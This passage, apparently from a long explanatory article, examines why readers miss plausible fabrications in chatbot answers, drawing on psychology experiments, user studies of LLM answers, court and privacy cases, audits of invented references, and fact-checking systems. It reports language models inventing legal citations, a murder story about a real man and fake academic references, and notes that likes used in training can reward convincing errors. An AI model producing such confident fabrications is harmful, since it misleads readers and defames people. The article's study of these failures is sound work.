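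A contradiction doesn't always lead people to reject the claim. If they trust the source and hold their own belief weakly, they may revise the belief instead. A reader who vaguely remembers that Lennon lived in New York might conclude that he had flown back.

How carefully people check also depends on whether they care. In experiments by the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, participants read statements about Hopi vocabulary, such as "A Monishna is a star", each followed by the word "true" or "false". If something distracted them when "false" appeared, they tended to remember the statement as true. Gilbert concluded that people accept everything at first and reject it only afterwards. Sperber and colleagues reply that the participants had no reason to care about Hopi vocabulary. Later experiments used statements that would matter more if false, such as "Patrick is a good father", and found no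 automatic acceptance. Like the Hopi vocabulary, an incidental date in a long chatbot answer probably matters too little to readers for them to check it carefully.

*A model of plausibility* (Connell and Keane, 2006) similarly describes a highly plausible scenario as one that fits prior knowledge well. But a scenario's wording can improve the fit. *Making the Implausible Plausible* (Connell, 2004) reports two experiments in which normally implausible scenarios seemed more plausible when people were led to connect the events in them. An invented reason for Lennon's visit, such as a family funeral in Liverpool, might make the talk seem more plausible in the same way.

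### Wrong names that fit the topic

Most people asked "How many animals of each kind did Moses take on the ark?" answer "two", although in the Bible Noah built the ark. Erickson and Mattson first tested this "Moses illusion" in 1981. Speckmann and Unkelbach (2020), in *Moses, money, and multiple-choice*, recount that participants gave the expected answer to 52.3% of such questions, even though they knew the right names and the experimenters had warned them that some questions might be faulty. When the question named Nixon instead of Moses, the illusion disappeared.

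Moses and Nixon differ in much the same way as a plausible falsehood and an absurd one. Later experiments compared wrong names that were closely or less closely related to the right one. Büttner (2002), in *Moses and the Ark*, a doctoral thesis, lists the results of many of these, including three Dutch studies by van Oostendorp and de Mul (1990), van Oostendorp and Kok (1990), and van Jaarsveld and colleagues (1997). Participants judged whether statements were true, and missed the following shares of the wrong names:

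| Study | Closely related name | Less related name |
|---|---|---|
| Van Oostendorp and de Mul | 29% | 16% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok | 30% | 17% |
| Van Oostendorp and Kok, after participants learned to associate the wrong name with the topic | 44% | 32% |
| Van Jaarsveld and colleagues | 25% | 10% |

The third row is the most informative because the researchers created the association themselves. Learning to pair a wrong name with words from the sentence's topic raised the share of missed errors by about 15 percentage points, whether or not the name was closely related to the right one. Cheang's team found that associations also made errors harder for probes to detect. People and probes may therefore miss some of the same errors, though nobody seems to have tested both on the same statements.

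One explanation is "partial matching", in which people accept a sentence once enough of it matches what they remember, without checking every word. In the claim that Moses took two animals of each kind on the ark, everything but the name matches the story of Noah, and Moses is also a figure from the Bible. People notice the error more often when their attention is on the name. In a French study from 1988, participants missed 9.2% of wrong names when the sentence emphasised them (as in "It was Moses who...") and 34.1% when it emphasised another word. Readers are therefore more likely to miss a wrong name or date in the background of a sentence than one that is its main point.

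Lack of effort explains only part of the illusion. Speckmann and Unkelbach gave 98 students 40 multiple-choice questions, half of them with a wrong name and all with "can't say" as an option. On the 20 faulty questions, the students chose the expected answer 9.7 times on average and "can't say" only 7.9 times. Some of these errors may have come from ignorance, since a separate group of students could supply only about 70% of the right names. In later experiments, paying participants for correct answers reduced the illusion only slightly. Instructions may help more. In another experiment by van Jaarsveld and colleagues, participants missed 18% of the errors when the instructions stressed accuracy and 33% when the instructions gave speed equal weight.

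People can miss even an absurdity if it fits the topic. Barton and Sanford (1993) asked people where to bury the survivors of a crash, and about 60% noticed that survivors do not need burying. When the question mentioned the "surviving dead", a contradiction in terms, only 23% noticed, probably because "dead" fits so well with burial. In another version, between 26% and 46% noticed the problem when the survivors came from a plane crash, compared with 73–93% for a bicycle crash. General knowledge is enough to reject all these questions, so an absurd falsehood is easy to catch only if the reader thinks of the relevant knowledge. The language models that Zhu and colleagues tested also went along with many absurd claims when a question assumed them.

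Making text harder to read can help people catch such errors. In *Fluency and the Detection of Misleading Questions*, a difficult font led more people to notice when a question contained the wrong name, but fewer people answered correctly when the name was right. In both cases, participants relied less on their first association, so they became more suspicious but not necessarily better at telling the two kinds of question apart.

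### Claims that readers have seen before

Repetition also makes a claim more familiar, and people tend to rate statements they have seen before as truer than new ones. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect. In *Prior Exposure Increases Perceived Accuracy of Fake News*, Pennycook, Cannon and Rand (2018) found that a small degree of plausibility was enough to produce the effect, but they found no effect for entirely implausible statements, such as "The Earth is a perfect square".

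In *Is Earth a Perfect Square?*, Lacassagne, Béna and Corneille (2022) tested the possible explanation that repetition may raise belief in every statement equally, but by too little to change a verdict of "false" on an absurd one. Suppose people's impressions of a claim vary around an average with a standard deviation of 1, and they call the claim true if their impression is above 0. If repetition raises the average by 0.2, a claim that starts at 0 goes from 50% "true" verdicts to 58%, while a claim that starts at −2 goes from 2.3% to 3.6%. The same increase in belief changes about six times as many verdicts for the more plausible claim.

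To detect such small changes, Lacassagne and colleagues asked 232 people to rate absurd statements, such as "Elephants run faster than cheetahs", from −50 (definitely false) to 50 (definitely true). Participants had already seen half of the statements five times. On average, they rated the repeated statements slightly less false than the new ones (−41.2 versus −43.6), but still far from true. Repetition raised the ratings of about 53% of participants and lowered those of 28%.

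A reader who doubts a chatbot's answer may ask again. If the model repeats the same false date, a self-consistent error, the second answer will look like confirmation and make the date more familiar.

### Details that explain an event

Every added detail is another thing that could be wrong. According to the conjunction rule of probability, two things can't both be true more often than either one is:

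P(A and B) ≤ P(A)

If an account contains four independent details, each 70% likely to be true, the chance that all four are true is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 24%. If the details depend on one another, the chance could be as low as 0, but it can't exceed 70%, because an account is never more likely to be true than its least likely detail.

People often find a more detailed account more probable. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, described a woman called Linda, who is outspoken, studied philosophy and cared deeply about social justice as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda is a bank teller or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second option, which cannot be more probable because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Tversky and Kahneman call this error the *conjunction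 fallacy*. They argue that people judge probability by how well each option matches the description, and that "feminist" improves the match.

Readers of a chatbot's answer usually see only one version of a claim, so experiments in which each participant judged a single version are more relevant. Tversky and Kahneman ran several in 1982, asking about events in the following year:

| Participants | Event alone | Average estimate | Event with a cause | Average estimate |
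|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | A flood in North America drowns more than 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes a flood that drowns more than 1,000 people | 3.1% |
| Mostly professional forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland, and the US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.47% |

An explanation can also make a past event seem more likely. Students read about a Mr P., a businessman with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked the possible findings of a police investigation by likelihood. When one finding was that he had killed an employee, 23% of students ranked it above his being a drug addict. When that finding included the motive "to prevent him from talking to the police", 50% did.

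In each of these cases, the added detail explains or predicts the event. The effect is weaker when the detail is unconnected to the event. In one question, 58% of students thought a randomly chosen man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than just to have had a heart attack. The share fell to 29% when the heart attack and the age belonged to different men. "14 March" does not explain why Lennon would speak in Liverpool, so these results provide little evidence about whether a date makes a claim more believable. They are better evidence about fabricated reasons, such as an invitation from a student society.

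Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1999), in *The 'Conjunction Fallacy' Revisited*, dispute that the answers about Linda are errors. In ordinary language, "probable" can also mean "plausible" or "credible", and the description of Linda would be irrelevant if the question were purely mathematical. When they asked 18 students to paraphrase "probability" in the Linda problem, only 7 of the 39 paraphrases were mathematical. They also compared several versions of the question:

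| Task | Participants who broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|
| Rank the options about Linda by probability | 82–88% |
| Estimate how many of 200 women like Linda fit each option | 0% and 13% (two experiments) |
| Estimate the probabilities for Linda, chosen at random from 200 such women | 67% |

The last two tasks both mention 200 women and ask for estimates, so Hertwig and Gigerenzer attribute most of the difference between them to the word "probability". In other studies, asking for estimates instead of rankings also helped, by about 30 percentage points. Tversky and Kahneman had already found that counting reduces the effect. In a survey question about age and heart attacks, 65% of students broke the rule when they estimated percentages, but only 25% did when they estimated numbers of people out of 100.

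This is a good objection to the claim that people cannot reason about probability, but not to the claim that details make an account more believable. If participants took "probable" to mean "credible", their answers show that they found the more detailed description more credible. Hertwig and Gigerenzer cite a study in which replacing "probability" with "believability" barely changed the rankings. Participants ranked eight statements, with 1 as the most probable or believable. "Feminist bank teller" had an average rank of 4.6 for probability and 4.8 for believability, ahead of "bank teller" at 5.9 and 5.7.

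The results also suggest that readers might judge a detailed claim better by asking how many of 100 similar claims would have every detail right, instead of how convincing this one sounds. The Linda experiments don't show whether this would work for chatbot answers.

### Why people trust a detailed witness

Details that explain nothing may still make a speaker seem reliable. In *Degree of Detail of Eyewitness Testimony and Mock Juror Judgments* (Bell and Loftus, 1988), mock jurors read conflicting eyewitness accounts from the two sides of a civil case in which a car had hit a pedestrian. The relative amount of detail in the accounts affected which side the jurors believed and how they divided the blame. Bell and Loftus (1989) called the influence of minor details "trivial persuasion".

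The effect may not be robust. According to *Are People Influenced by Trivial Details?*, a web article from Psychology and Society, Bell and Jones (1994) found no statistically significant effect of minor details on judgements of honesty in four studies. Such details could still affect how good a witness's memory seems, since an honest witness can be mistaken. The article also cites a 1981 study in which witnesses who correctly identified the culprit remembered peripheral details less accurately. Jurors who take such details as a sign of a good memory for faces may therefore be wrong.

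But trusting details can be sensible when the risk is a lie rather than a bad memory. Sperber and colleagues point out that speakers want to influence their listeners, and a false statement sometimes does this better than a true one. A liar who gives a time and place, however, also gives the listener a way to expose the lie. The psychologists Galit Nahari and Aldert Vrij based a lie-detection method, the *verifiability approach*, on this problem. Liars want to include details to seem honest, but they avoid details that an investigator could check. The method therefore counts only checkable details, such as a phone call or a meeting with a named person.

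Suppose honest speakers include a checkable date in 60% of their accounts and liars in 20%. If a listener initially thinks that honesty and lying are equally likely, hearing a date should raise the estimated chance of honesty to

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.2) = 75%

Now suppose a language model includes a date in 60% of its true accounts and 60% of its false ones. The same calculation gives 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.6) = 50%, so the date provides no evidence. A reader who treats the model like a human witness will still raise the estimate to 75%.

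These percentages are invented, but details are probably a weaker sign of truth in a model's answers. A model can write a date just as easily whether or not it has learned the fact, and fear of being caught does not stop it. As Kalai and colleagues argue, the usual tests also reward exact answers over vague ones. Details would still carry some information if a model tended to be vaguer about things it had not learned. How much they carry probably depends on the model and the request, since a user who demands an exact date will often get one.

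### When details lower belief

Details make an account less believable when they clash with each other or with what the reader knows. Tversky and Kahneman described a man called Bill as unimaginative and generally lifeless. Participants thought he was probably bored by music, but they judged "Bill is bored by music and plays jazz for a hobby" less probable than either half alone. Details also don't help when the reader has no other information for them to fit. When the researchers left out Linda's description and called her only a "31-year-old woman", almost everyone ranked "feminist bank teller" as less probable than either "feminist" or "bank teller".

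More details also give a knowledgeable reader more chances to notice a mistake. If a reader has an independent 10% chance of spotting each of four false details, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. For someone who knows nothing about the subject, the chance stays near zero however many details the account includes. The date in the Liverpool talk could therefore expose the fabrication to a Lennon biographer while making it more convincing to a casual fan.

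## How well do readers catch fabrications in AI answers?

Most of the psychology experiments on believable details used text written by people. Researchers at Pennsylvania State University and Seoul National University have since run three experiments with answers from language models. The first compared subtle errors with gross ones, which is close to comparing plausible fabrications with absurd ones.

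### Subtle and gross errors about the same facts

Nahar, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Fakes of Varying Shades*, took 54 questions from TruthfulQA, the collection built around common misconceptions, and had GPT-3.5 write three answers to each. One answer was correct, one contained subtle fabrications, and one contained large, noticeable ones. Two of the questions show the difference:

| Question | Correct answer | Subtle error | Gross error |
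|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is the sun from space? | White | Pale violet | Neon green, a fact that space agencies had kept secret |
| How did Napoleon's height compare with the average? | At 5 ft 6.5 in, slightly below it | At 5 ft 4 in, notably below it | At 7 ft 2 in, far above it |

In January 2024, 419 people in the United States each read 18 answers, six of each kind, and rated them from 1 (completely inaccurate) to 5 (completely accurate). About half of the participants saw a warning beside every answer that it might contain inaccurate information about "people, places, or facts". The results were:

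| Measure | Correct answers | Subtle errors | Gross errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rating, no warning | 3.98 | 3.29 | 2.56 |
| Average rating, with warning | 4.00 | 3.13 | 2.30 |
| Share judged inaccurate, no warning | 9% | 25% | 48% |
| Share judged inaccurate, with warning | 8% | 32% | 57% |

Readers could accept an answer as accurate, reject it or say they were unsure. Without a warning, they accepted half of the subtle errors and 27% of the gross ones. Treated as a detector, they would have an AUROC of about 0.63 for subtle errors and 0.76 for gross ones, where 0.5 is chance. They rejected subtle errors nearly three times as often as correct answers, and they had the option of being unsure, so the researchers' description of the detection rates as at or below chance seems too harsh.

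The warning lowered the average rating by 0.16 for subtle errors and 0.26 for gross ones, and barely changed the rating for correct answers. It therefore made readers slightly better at telling true from false, but it helped less with subtle errors, which they were most likely to miss.

Participants could also press buttons to like, dislike or share an answer. They liked 71% of the correct answers, 52% of those with subtle errors and 34% of those with gross errors, and the warning did not significantly change these rates. Developers who use such likes in training can end up rewarding convincing errors.

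GPT-3.5 made these errors on request, so they may differ from the mistakes it makes by accident. The two kinds of error also differ in more than their distance from the truth. The claim about a neon green sun reads like a conspiracy theory, which could make readers doubt it whatever colour it named. The subtle error about Napoleon repeats a popular belief that he was very short, while a pale violet sun may seem absurd to many readers. Few of the questions invite a claim about an event that never happened, such as the Liverpool talk.

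### Newer models and web search

Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Catch Me if You Search*, ran a similar test with 560 people and answers from GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1. One group saw only the answers. A second also saw the top three Google results for each question, and a third had to run a search themselves. The average ratings were:

| Group | Correct answers | Subtle errors | Gross errors |
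|---|---|---|---|
| No search results | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Search results supplied | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Participants searched | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Without search results, readers rated subtle errors 0.32 below correct answers, less than half the 0.69 gap in the 2024 experiment. Newer models may write more convincing errors, but the researchers also changed the instructions for writing them, which could instead explain the smaller gap.

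Search results made readers more sceptical of both kinds of error. About 91% of the results included a correct answer, yet readers still rated the subtle errors above the midpoint of the scale on average, perhaps because they did not look closely or did not see that the correct answer conflicted with the AI's. Participants who searched for themselves rated errors lower and correct answers higher.

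Readers did seem to sense that the subtle errors were difficult. In all three groups, they were less confident when rating these than when rating correct answers or gross errors. Participants who enjoy demanding thought more gave gross errors lower ratings, but they did no better on subtle errors. This makes sense if a subtle error conflicts with a fact the reader has never learned, because thinking harder cannot supply that fact.

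For their third experiment, reported in *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) again used newer models, showing 599 people correct and false answers from GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants rated correct answers about 3.9 on average and false ones about 3.1. The gap of 0.82 is larger than the gap for subtle errors in either earlier experiment, so these studies give no sign that readers find each new generation's errors harder to spot. But the third experiment did not separate subtle errors from gross ones, and its false answers may have included both.

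This experiment mainly compared false answers with refusals. Most participants saw the system decline two or four of their 18 questions. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, even though they rated the false answers as less accurate than correct ones. Readers may therefore prefer an answer they suspect is wrong to no answer. On a five-point scale, satisfaction with an unexplained refusal averaged about 1.2. A short explanation, such as saying that the system had found conflicting information, raised this to 1.9 when refusals were rare but made little difference when they were more frequent.

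Refusals also had no effect on how accurate the system's other answers seemed to participants. They apparently did not infer that a system that sometimes declines to answer is more confident in the answers it does give.

### Explanations and citations that win trust

The false answers in these three experiments were all made to order. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, instead used models' own answers, including their own mistakes. In the first of two experiments, 122 people each read 40 answers with the model's explanations and estimated the chance that each answer was correct. The researchers compared these estimates with the model's internal probabilities, which the participants could not see. The AUROCs were:

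| Model and type of question | Model's probabilities | Readers' estimates |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.59 |
| PaLM 2, multiple choice | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| GPT-4o, trivia | 0.78 | 0.59 |

Readers did only slightly better than guessing. The explanations evidently left out much of the evidence of error in the model's probabilities. The researchers chose questions that covered a wide range of model confidence, so the scores might differ on a more typical set.

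The second experiment, with 179 participants, tested what makes an explanation convincing by varying its length and the confidence of its wording. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The briefest version gave no reasons, only a sentence such as "I am sure that the answer is [A]."

Longer explanations made readers more confident in the answers but no better at judging them. The average AUROC was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the single sentence, a difference that could be due to chance. Most participants had no specialist knowledge of the subjects, so they probably could not use the extra reasons to check the answer. On the multiple-choice questions, participants also gave their own answers, which matched the model's 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and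 the model was right 39% of the time.

Wording had a more useful effect. Readers gave lower estimates when an explanation began with "I am not sure" and higher ones when it began with "I am sure". The researchers then looked only at cases where the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. There, readers' estimates were closer to the true accuracy and separated right answers from wrong ones better than in the first experiment. This analysis simulated matched wording with existing data and did not test a new system, and the participants' own answers did not become more accurate. Matched wording would also not help readers catch errors that a model makes with high certainty, since the model would present them confidently.

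Citations can also make an answer seem reliable. Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, built a website where 303 people each asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on the group, the answers had no citations, one or five. The researchers' program added the citations after ChatGPT had answered, so they did not show where it had found its information. They came either from a Google search based on the answer or at random from searches for other participants' questions.

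Answers with citations got higher trust ratings, and one citation raised them as much as five. The effect was small, with the number of citations accounting for less than 1% of the variation in ratings. The test also overstates how certain the result is, because it treated ten ratings by one person as if they came from ten people. Random citations earned less trust than relevant ones. According to the abstract, even random citations raised trust compared with none. But the main text directly compares these two conditions only for answers whose citations participants had checked, and the difference there was not significant (averages of 7.55 and 7.73).

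Participants checked the citations of only 193 out of 1,976 answers, or 9.8%. "Checking" meant moving the mouse over a number to reveal a web address, so participants probably read the sources even less often. Those who checked tended to trust the answer less, but they may have checked because they already had doubts. The experiment did not record whether the answers were true, so it shows that citations affect trust, but not that they cause readers to miss errors. Fan's team found that models often cite real sources that do not support the models' claims, an error that readers would miss if they did not open the source.

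### Legal authorities that never existed

None of these experiments tested professionals on their own subject, but a court case shows how a fabrication can get past several of them. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (2025), an insurance dispute in the US District Court for the Central District of California, the court appointed a retired judge, Michael Wilner, as special master, an official who handles part of a case. He had to decide which internal documents the insurer could withhold from the policyholder. Her lawyers sent him a ten-page brief with 27 legal citations, about nine of which were wrong.

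Wilner found two of the errors himself:

- *National Steel Products v. Superior Court* is a real California decision, but the brief quoted a passage from it that does not exist.
- *Booth v. Allstate* came with a volume, a page number, a year and a short quotation. Wilner searched a legal database for the citation and for the names, and found no such case.

The judge looked up these decisions to learn more about them, not because he doubted them. He wrote in his order that the authorities had persuaded "or at least intrigued" him, and that he came close to including them in a judicial order. He also noted that the false material described the law fairly accurately, so his general legal knowledge gave him little reason to reject it. The Liverpool talk is similar, because everything a casual fan knows about Lennon fits the claim.

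The lawyers had missed the errors too. One of them had used AI tools to write an outline, and colleagues at a second firm put the outline's research into the brief without checking it or knowing it came from AI. When Wilner asked about the two authorities, the lawyers removed them and resubmitted the brief with about half a dozen errors still in it. The full extent of the errors emerged only after he ordered the lawyers to explain under oath what had happened and to review every citation. He rejected the briefs and made the two firms pay $31,100.

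Wilner had looked up only some of the decisions, so his two out of nine doesn't measure the share of errors an expert would catch. Both errors were easy to confirm once he looked. The lawyers failed in a similar way, since nobody at either firm seems to have checked the research before filing it.

### A crime that never happened

Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian man, asked ChatGPT about himself. It replied that he had murdered two of his children, tried to murder a third and received a 21-year prison sentence. None of this had happened. But the story gave his real home town and the correct number and gender of his children, according to *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement by the European privacy organisation noyb. noyb filed a complaint with Norway's data protection authority in March 2025, arguing that the answer broke the European Union's rules on the accuracy of personal data.

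Like the Liverpool talk, this is an invented event with real details, but it is about someone with no public biography to contradict it. noyb does not explain how ChatGPT got the family details right, and some could have been lucky guesses. An acquaintance who recognised the details might still take them as a sign that the rest was true.

Holmen could reject the story immediately because it was about his own life. There is no record of anyone else believing it, so the case is evidence of what a model can produce rather than what readers accept. The BBC's *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children* quotes his fear that "someone could read this output and believe it is true". noyb reports that ChatGPT stopped repeating the story after OpenAI enabled it to search the web for information about people.

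### Invented references in published papers

Academic reviewers read more sceptically than most people, but they also miss invented references. Shmatko, Adam and colleagues, in *GPTZero finds 100 new hallucinations in NeurIPS 2025 accepted papers*, checked 4,841 papers from NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, and confirmed 100 such references. They work for GPTZero, whose detection software they used, so they had an interest in finding errors. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports at least 53 affected papers, about 1% of those accepted. Three to five researchers had reviewed each affected paper.

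Some references had invented authors, invented titles or false publication details, often in combination. The papers that cited them were real research, and a reviewer who concentrated on the methods and results would have had little reason to look up each reference. As in the Moses illusion, people are more likely to miss a wrong name when it is not the main point of the text.

Another audit, *HalluCitation Matters* (2026), also found invented references in about 300 (1.7%) of 17,842 papers from three series of language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. A program looked for each cited title in a database of papers, and people then searched for the titles it could not match.

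The most recent counts suggest that the problem is growing. In 2026, reviewers for one of those conferences, run by the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), identified many non-existent references, and the organisers rejected the papers that contained them. Final checks on the accepted papers then found over 100 more with such references, according to the *ACL Statement on Desk Rejecting Papers with Hallucinated References*. An automated system flagged possible cases, and senior organisers confirmed that the references did not exist. The conference withdrew its acceptance of these papers, but later allowed them to go through the normal resubmission process.

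*Testing Our Foundations* (2026) reports 30 invented references in 14 papers on computing education. At SIGCSE TS, a conference in the field, the number rose from 3 in 2025 to 17 in 2026. A single paper can change such small numbers a lot. One paper at another conference contained seven invented references.

This audit started with 464 suspicious references, and the researchers confirmed 30 of them, about one in 15, as fabrications. They deliberately counted only clear cases, so some of the others may also be fabricated. But a real reference with a misspelled title or a wrong year can look much like an invented one, so someone has to investigate each case to tell them apart.

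### Why known cases cannot give a miss rate

All these fabrications are known because somebody eventually caught them. To find out how often readers miss a fabrication, one would need two numbers:

miss rate = errors missed / (errors caught + errors missed)

Court records mostly contain errors that somebody caught, so they don't show how many went unnoticed. Audits of published papers count the errors that reviewers missed, but not the ones they had already caught. For example, an audit might find 100 invented references in a conference's papers. Reviewers missed 10% of the total if they had caught 900 others, but 80% if they had caught only 25. ACL comes closest to reporting both numbers, but it says only that reviewers found "many", and the audit would have missed some errors too.

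Known cases are also a biased sample of fabrications. An invented reference is unusually easy to expose because searching for its title should show whether it exists. All four audits tested only whether the cited work existed, so a real paper that did not support the claim would have passed. Holmen's case became public because the false story was about the person who asked and was serious enough to justify a complaint. If ChatGPT had told a stranger that Holmen once gave a talk in a neighbouring town, probably nobody would have noticed or objected.

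Users' own reports have the same weakness. In the survey reported in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants said they had experienced hallucinations. More than half of these said the main sign was poor quality, but checking for poor quality would catch an absurd or badly written answer much more easily than a plausible one. Another 14% of participants did not know whether they had been affected. One of them wrote, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected."

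## How can someone check an event that never happened?

People caught most of the known fabrications by looking something up, but how much a lookup can prove depends on the claim. If a chatbot gives the wrong date for John Lennon's death, a reader can refute it with any reliable biography, because a death has only one date. An invented talk is harder to refute, because a person can give any number of talks and biographies don't list the ones that never took place. Someone who searches for the Liverpool talk will probably find nothing.

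### What a failed search shows

A failed search is strong evidence against an event only if a real event of that kind would probably have left a record. Assuming that a search for an invented event always finds nothing, the calculation is:

belief after the search = b × u / (b × u + 1 − b)

Here b is the belief before the search, and u is the chance that a real event would leave no record that the search could find. The results for three illustrative values of u are:

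| Chance that a real event leaves no findable record (u) | Belief after starting at 50% | Belief after starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 31% |
| 20% | 17% | 64% |
| 60% | 38% | 84% |

A public talk by a former Beatle in 1972 would have attracted reporters, so the first row probably applies to the Liverpool talk. A talk by a local historian in the same hall might have left only a poster, so finding no record of it shows little. The type of event matters too. Arve Hjalmar Holmen was a private person, but a real conviction for murdering two children would have left court records and news reports. The last column shows that a reader who trusts the chatbot may reasonably keep believing in an invented event involving an obscure person, even after a search finds nothing.

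Some records are meant to be complete, so a search of them is very unlikely to miss a real entry. When Michael Wilner found no trace of *Booth v. Allstate* in a legal database, that came close to refuting the citation. For other events, it helps to search a source that would have covered them, such as a university's student newspaper from the week of a supposed talk. If two independent sources would each miss 60% of real talks, both would miss only 36%, and finding nothing in either would lower the probability that the talk happened from 50% to 26%.

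Saeed and Razniewski (2026), in *LLMpedia*, show how quickly the evidence runs out. They had GPT-5-mini write about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with the engineer Vannevar Bush and then following the links in each new article. Another model compared the claims in a sample of articles with Wikipedia's article on the same subject, if there was one:

| Links from the first article | Subjects with a Wikipedia article | Claims supported | Claims refuted | Claims lacking evidence |
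|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 94.0% | 2.0% | 4.0% |
| 3 | 84% | 80.3% | 0.6% | 19.1% |
| 6 | 51% | 56.0% | 1.0% | 43.0% |

A checker can use Wikipedia to refute a wrong birth year but rarely an invented lecture, so most invented events would end up in the last column. The refuted share stayed at 2% or below, but this doesn't establish Saeed and Razniewski's conclusion that the model did not make more false claims about obscure subjects. The figures are also consistent with a model that makes up more as its subjects become more obscure.

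### Details that create a conflict

A specific detail can make a claim possible to refute. "Lennon once spoke at the University of Liverpool" is hard to rule out because he lived in the city for years. But if the claim gives a date after he moved to New York, a biography showing that he never returned to Britain is enough to refute it, just as one source is enough to refute a wrong date of death.

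A reader can search for a fact that would make the event impossible, instead of searching for the event itself. For example, the person may have been abroad or already dead, or the venue may not have opened yet. This is harder if nobody recorded the person's movements, although the venue's history may still help.

Language models may not check for such conflicts unless asked. In one case study in *AgentAbstain* (2026), none of eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, detected the spatial impossibility in a task. This was only one task, but checking places and dates depends on detecting this kind of problem.

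### Checking a text claim by claim

Automated fact-checkers for long answers usually work in three steps:

1. A language model splits the answer into short claims that make sense on their own.
2. A program searches for evidence about each claim.
3. A model labels each claim as supported, refuted or lacking evidence.

Two early systems for checking claims were FActScore (2023), which used Wikipedia, and SAFE (2024), which used Google Search. FActScore labeled claims only "supported" or "not supported", so it did not separate claims that the evidence contradicts from claims that the evidence doesn't mention. VeriScore (2024) added a third label for claims that the evidence neither supports nor contradicts. For an event that never happened, this is often the only label that the evidence justifies.

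In *ElementCheck*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) tested a newer system on 380 AI answers. Of the claims that people had checked, 4,098 were supported, 309 were refuted and about twice as many, 613, lacked evidence. One of the 613 was that Paula Radcliffe used caffeine gels when she set her marathon world record in 2003. Like the Liverpool talk, this claim adds a believable detail to a real person's life, but it may well be true.

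ElementCheck's balanced accuracy (its average accuracy across the three labels) was between 50% and 56%, depending on the model it used. Guessing would give 33%. With GPT-5.1, it correctly labelled 81% of the sentences that lacked evidence, partly because GPT-5.1 tends to choose that label, but only 25% of those that the evidence refuted. A user would therefore often not learn that a claim conflicts with the record.

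Other systems check one claim at a time. Researchers often test them on AVeriTeC, a collection of real claims from fact-checking organisations, which has a fourth label for conflicting evidence. In *OpenFC*, Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to search the web and decide when it had enough evidence. It labelled 75.4% of the AVeriTeC claims correctly, compared with 77.0% for GPT-5.4 with web search. But their macro-F1 scores, which average F1 over the labels, weighting rare and common ones equally, were only 52.2% and 48.5%, so both systems must do much worse on some labels than on others. The rare labels in AVeriTeC are "conflicting evidence" and "not enough information", which make up about 16% of the training claims together.

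The results of a 2025 contest, which Akhtar, Aly and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 2nd Automated Verification of Textual Claims (AVeriTeC) Shared Task*, point the same way. The systems had to use open models on a single graphics card and take no more than a minute per claim. The winner scored 33.17%, and no system scored above 0.1 out of 1 on claims without enough evidence, according to Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*

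Models do much better on such claims when someone else has done the searching. Pavlíček and colleagues gave four open models 300 AVeriTeC claims, each with the evidence that human annotators had collected and some passages about other claims. The models correctly labelled 33 to 42 of the 45 claims that lacked enough evidence. But the model that got 42 right was extremely cautious and reached a definite verdict on only 79 of the 300 claims. Given only the passages about other claims, two of the models and two systems built from them still reached a verdict on 7–14% of claims, perhaps partly from memory.

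The contest scored systems differently, so the results aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that searching causes much of the difficulty. A system that finds nothing has to judge whether it has searched thoroughly enough, while the models in the second test only had to read what they were given. Larger models may also be worse at declining to answer when the evidence is insufficient. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (2026) cites research in which large models tended to answer anyway. But in the test by Pavlíček and colleagues, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model declined to decide far more often than a 9-billion-parameter one.

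### A false whole with true parts

Checking claims separately can miss a false connection between them. In *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025) took summaries of books and television episodes and had a model retell the events in a different order. In their example, a man is violent towards his partner, who then leaves him and goes out with someone else. The false version puts the outing first, so it seems to have provoked the violence, even though each event is still true.

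FActScore distinguished true accounts from false ones with an AUROC of 0.50, no better than guessing. GPT-4o mini, the model FActScore used, scored 0.64 when it judged each account as a whole, the best result of any existing method tested. Zheng and colleagues built a method that splits the text but also checks the order of events, and it beat the other splitting methods by over 8%.

A program might split the Liverpool talk into "Lennon gave a talk in Liverpool", "Lennon gave a talk at a university" and "Lennon gave a talk in March 1972". Evidence of three different appearances could support all three claims, although no single talk fits them all. ElementCheck reduces this risk by giving the model the whole sentence at every check, but it can still miss a false connection between sentences.

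### Checking the question first

Sometimes the user supplies the false event. "What did Lennon talk about at the University of Liverpool on 14 March 1972?" assumes that the talk took place, and the models that Zhu and colleagues tested often accepted such premises. Qin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Let It Hallucinate*, try to catch the problem before the model answers:

1. GPT-4o mini rewrites the question as a relation between entities, such as Nominated(*The Return of the King*, Academy Award for Best Director).
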